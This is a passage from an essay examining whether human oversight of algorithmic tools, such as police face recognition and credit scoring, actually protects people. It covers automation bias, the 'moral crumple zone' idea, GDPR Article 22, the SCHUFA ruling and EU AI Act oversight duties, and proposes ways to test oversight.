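2. People can't reliably provide that oversight, because they miss errors and also override good outputs.
3. The condition therefore gives the public little protection, but it makes a flawed tool look acceptable and moves the blame for its errors onto the overseer.

Detroit is a partial counterexample to the claim that oversight rules allow flawed tools into use. According to ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the city had no policy on face recognition at the time of the Williams arrest, so police adopted the tool without an oversight rule, and later rules restricted it. Oversight is also often one safeguard among several. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the oversight duty in EU law as a way to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards.

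Some people can oversee algorithms. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators caught a system's errors, and the endoscopists described earlier corrected far more wrong answers than they introduced. West Fargo's police seem to have managed it too. But Green needs to show only that lawmakers can't assume oversight works wherever they require it. The evidence on automation bias supports that claim, and so does the difference between Fargo and West Fargo.

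It is harder to test whether oversight rules make flawed tools respectable, because nobody knows which tools agencies would have dropped without the rules. Officials do sometimes defend a tool by pointing to the people who work with it. After police in Jacksonville wrongly arrested another man, Jalil Richardson, the sheriff's office called face recognition "just one tool in a large toolbox". Reason found that a photo line-up was the only other investigative technique anyone had identified.

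An oversight rule can also help the victim of an error. Osorio's lawyers can point to the department's written policy to show that the detective should have known better. But their lawsuit is against the detective, not the company that made the software, so the case also fits Green's worry about who gets blamed.

Under Green's alternative, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all before adopting one, and show evidence that people can oversee it in the proposed way. The public would then review and approve that justification. Drug regulators similarly expect evidence before they accept a model for a particular use.

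A police department could gather such evidence by giving investigators old, solved cases with new search results, some from databases that don't contain the offender. It would count how often the investigators asked for a warrant against an innocent person. If 100 tests produced no such request, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. It would take about 300 tests without one to lower that limit to 1%. Investigators who know they are being tested may also be more careful than usual.

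One objection to this approach is that agencies rarely test their existing methods either. If a department tests only new tools, it may keep an existing method that is worse, such as having witnesses leaf through albums of mug shots. The test should therefore include current practice, which makes it more expensive but also more useful.

### Who absorbs the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes people who take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The term compares them to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, because they protect the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which many people put down to operator error. A light in the control room had led the operators to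 believe that a valve was closed when it was stuck open, but the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.

An arrest in Reno, Nevada, fits the idea only in part. In September 2023 a casino's face-recognition system matched Jason Killinger to a man the casino had banned for falling asleep on the premises. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, Killinger was carrying several identity documents with a different name from the banned man's, including a driving licence with his photo. The officer, Richard Jager, phoned his sergeant, who told him to arrest Killinger so that fingerprints could establish his identity. Jager suspected that Killinger had an accomplice at the motor vehicle department. In January 2026 Jager testified that the arrest should never have happened and took full responsibility.

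Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, Jager had good evidence and could have let Killinger go, so he deserves some of the blame. But he was new to the job, his sergeant had advised the arrest, and the department had no policy on a technology that its officers regularly relied on. If the city accepted his apology and changed nothing, the next new officer could easily make the same mistake.

Overseers seem to feel less involved when they have no real choice. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, than participants who had such a choice. This concerns how overseers see their own part, whereas Elish is concerned with how other people judge them, and an overseer may reasonably feel powerless yet still be the only person named in an inquiry.

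In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven look for responsibility throughout a system's design and use. They propose two conditions for human control. *Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it. *Tracing* means that the system's effects can be traced back to at least one person who understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

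If Dillon's account is correct, tracking failed in his case, because the plate records, his scar and the distance were all reasons to stop and none changed the outcome. Tracing is harder to assess because knowledge was spread across several people. An image examiner may understand how unreliable a blurred photo is, while the investigator knows about the suspect's alibi and the judge knows neither. Detroit's disclosure rule helps by passing the examiner's knowledge on to the people who decide.

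The person who satisfies tracing need not be the last one to handle the case. It could be a police chief who bought the software, knew its limits and decided how officers would use it. Tracing therefore helps correct the habit of blaming the nearest operator, but an organisation still has to decide in advance who this person is, or everyone involved can blame someone else.

### What European law requires

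Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, for example when the processing is necessary for a contract or the person has given explicit consent. In those two cases, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and contest the decision. A separate EU directive covers police work.

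The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a nominal human decision-maker. Suppose a bank employee refuses a loan whenever a credit agency's score is low. The agency can say it only supplied a number, and the bank can say a person decided.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this arrangement in December 2023, in a case involving the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan, and the applicant asked SCHUFA for information about their credit score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, applicants could lack legal protection because one organisation produces the score and another decides on the loan.

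The judgment set no percentage to define "strongly". If a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores, the score probably determines the decision. But the employees might have reached the same conclusions by reading the files, just as planning officers may approve a draft because it is correct. To tell which is happening, a court would need to know what employees do when the file contradicts the score.

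*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) interprets Article 22 of the GDPR as being about whether a human was present in the decision chain, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as requiring effective oversight. It argues that a person on the loop who can really intervene may protect people better than a person in the loop who approves everything. This is a good argument against nominal oversight, but the contrast between the two laws is too sharp after the SCHUFA judgment, because the court considered the score's actual influence and not just whether a bank employee took part.

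Article 14 applies to systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, which include many used for hiring, credit scoring and police work. Developers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises what those people must be able to do:

- understand the system's capacities and limits;
- stay alert to automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
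- disregard or override it;
- stop the system.

Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. Together these duties cover causal power and adequate knowledge quite well, but they cover intentions much less, so a manager whose bonus depends on accepting outputs quickly could still qualify as an overseer. Knowing about automation bias also doesn't prevent it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* describes clinicians' over-reliance on decision support as a failure that the law anticipates but can't prevent.

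Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately verify a remote biometric identification, such as a face match, before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border control. Detroit's experience suggests that a second reviewer will help most if they examine different evidence, such as travel records, instead of the same two photos.

The EU has postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as recruitment software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Until those dates, organisations can run these systems in the EU without meeting Article 14.

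A revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must adopt into national law by 9 December 2026, shifts some responsibility towards manufacturers. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* notes that courts may presume a product was defective if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. This could help someone injured by faulty medical software, who would otherwise have to explain how the model failed. The directive would do little for someone in Dillon's position, because it covers harms such as injury and property damage, not the loss of liberty.

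### Testing whether oversight works

Several frameworks published in 2026 try to make effective oversight something an organisation can examine. Gaube and colleagues define it by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. To notice a problem, a person must have access to the relevant information, detect it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the authority and skill to act, and an action that is feasible at that moment.

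The framework also treats checking single outputs, monitoring the system over time and enforcing the rules as separate tasks. In face recognition, an investigator would check a single match, someone else would track how many matches end in dropped charges, and a compliance officer would make sure nobody builds a line-up based on a match alone. Dillon's investigator could not have discovered from one case that searching a whole database was producing too many lookalikes.

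Gaube and colleagues turned these ideas into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two formally designated overseers might each leave the job to the other. The template can therefore reveal gaps in planned oversight, but the researchers didn't measure whether organisations that use it catch more errors. They also acknowledge that compliance criteria are difficult to turn into tests.

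*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) converts Article 14 into a checklist for hiring systems. It includes questions about who is responsible for oversight, whether overseers are trained to recognise risks and whether the design includes mandatory human steps. A company with purely nominal oversight could answer all of these satisfactorily by naming a recruiter, sending her on a course and requiring her to click "approve". The checklist is useful for finding missing safeguards, but it can't show that existing ones work.

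*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) proposes a more demanding test. Every important decision should be recorded with the condition that would have reversed it, and a second reader then uses the record to predict what would happen if the facts changed. Lumbroso designed the test for AI agents that carry out delegated work, but it could also apply to officials. An investigator who notes only that two faces look alike gives a colleague nothing to look up. If the investigator also wrote, "I would drop this suspect if his car had been in another county that night," the colleague could search the plate records.

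The evidence for this test is still thin. Lumbroso offers three episodes from his own work and calls them illustrations, not controlled evidence. He also cites a study of felony sentencing in Virginia, in which judges departed from the same risk score in racially patterned ways. They did not have to record their reasons in a form others could assess, and only a later statistical analysis revealed the pattern. The study is a good argument for keeping better records, but it doesn't show that they would have changed the sentences. People can also invent a convincing condition after they have decided.

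To test whether such records improve checking, an agency could randomly assign half its staff to write down what would change their minds, plant the same kinds of errors in both groups' normal work, and compare how many errors each group catches. If staff usually catch 30% of planted errors, about 90 errors in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50%.
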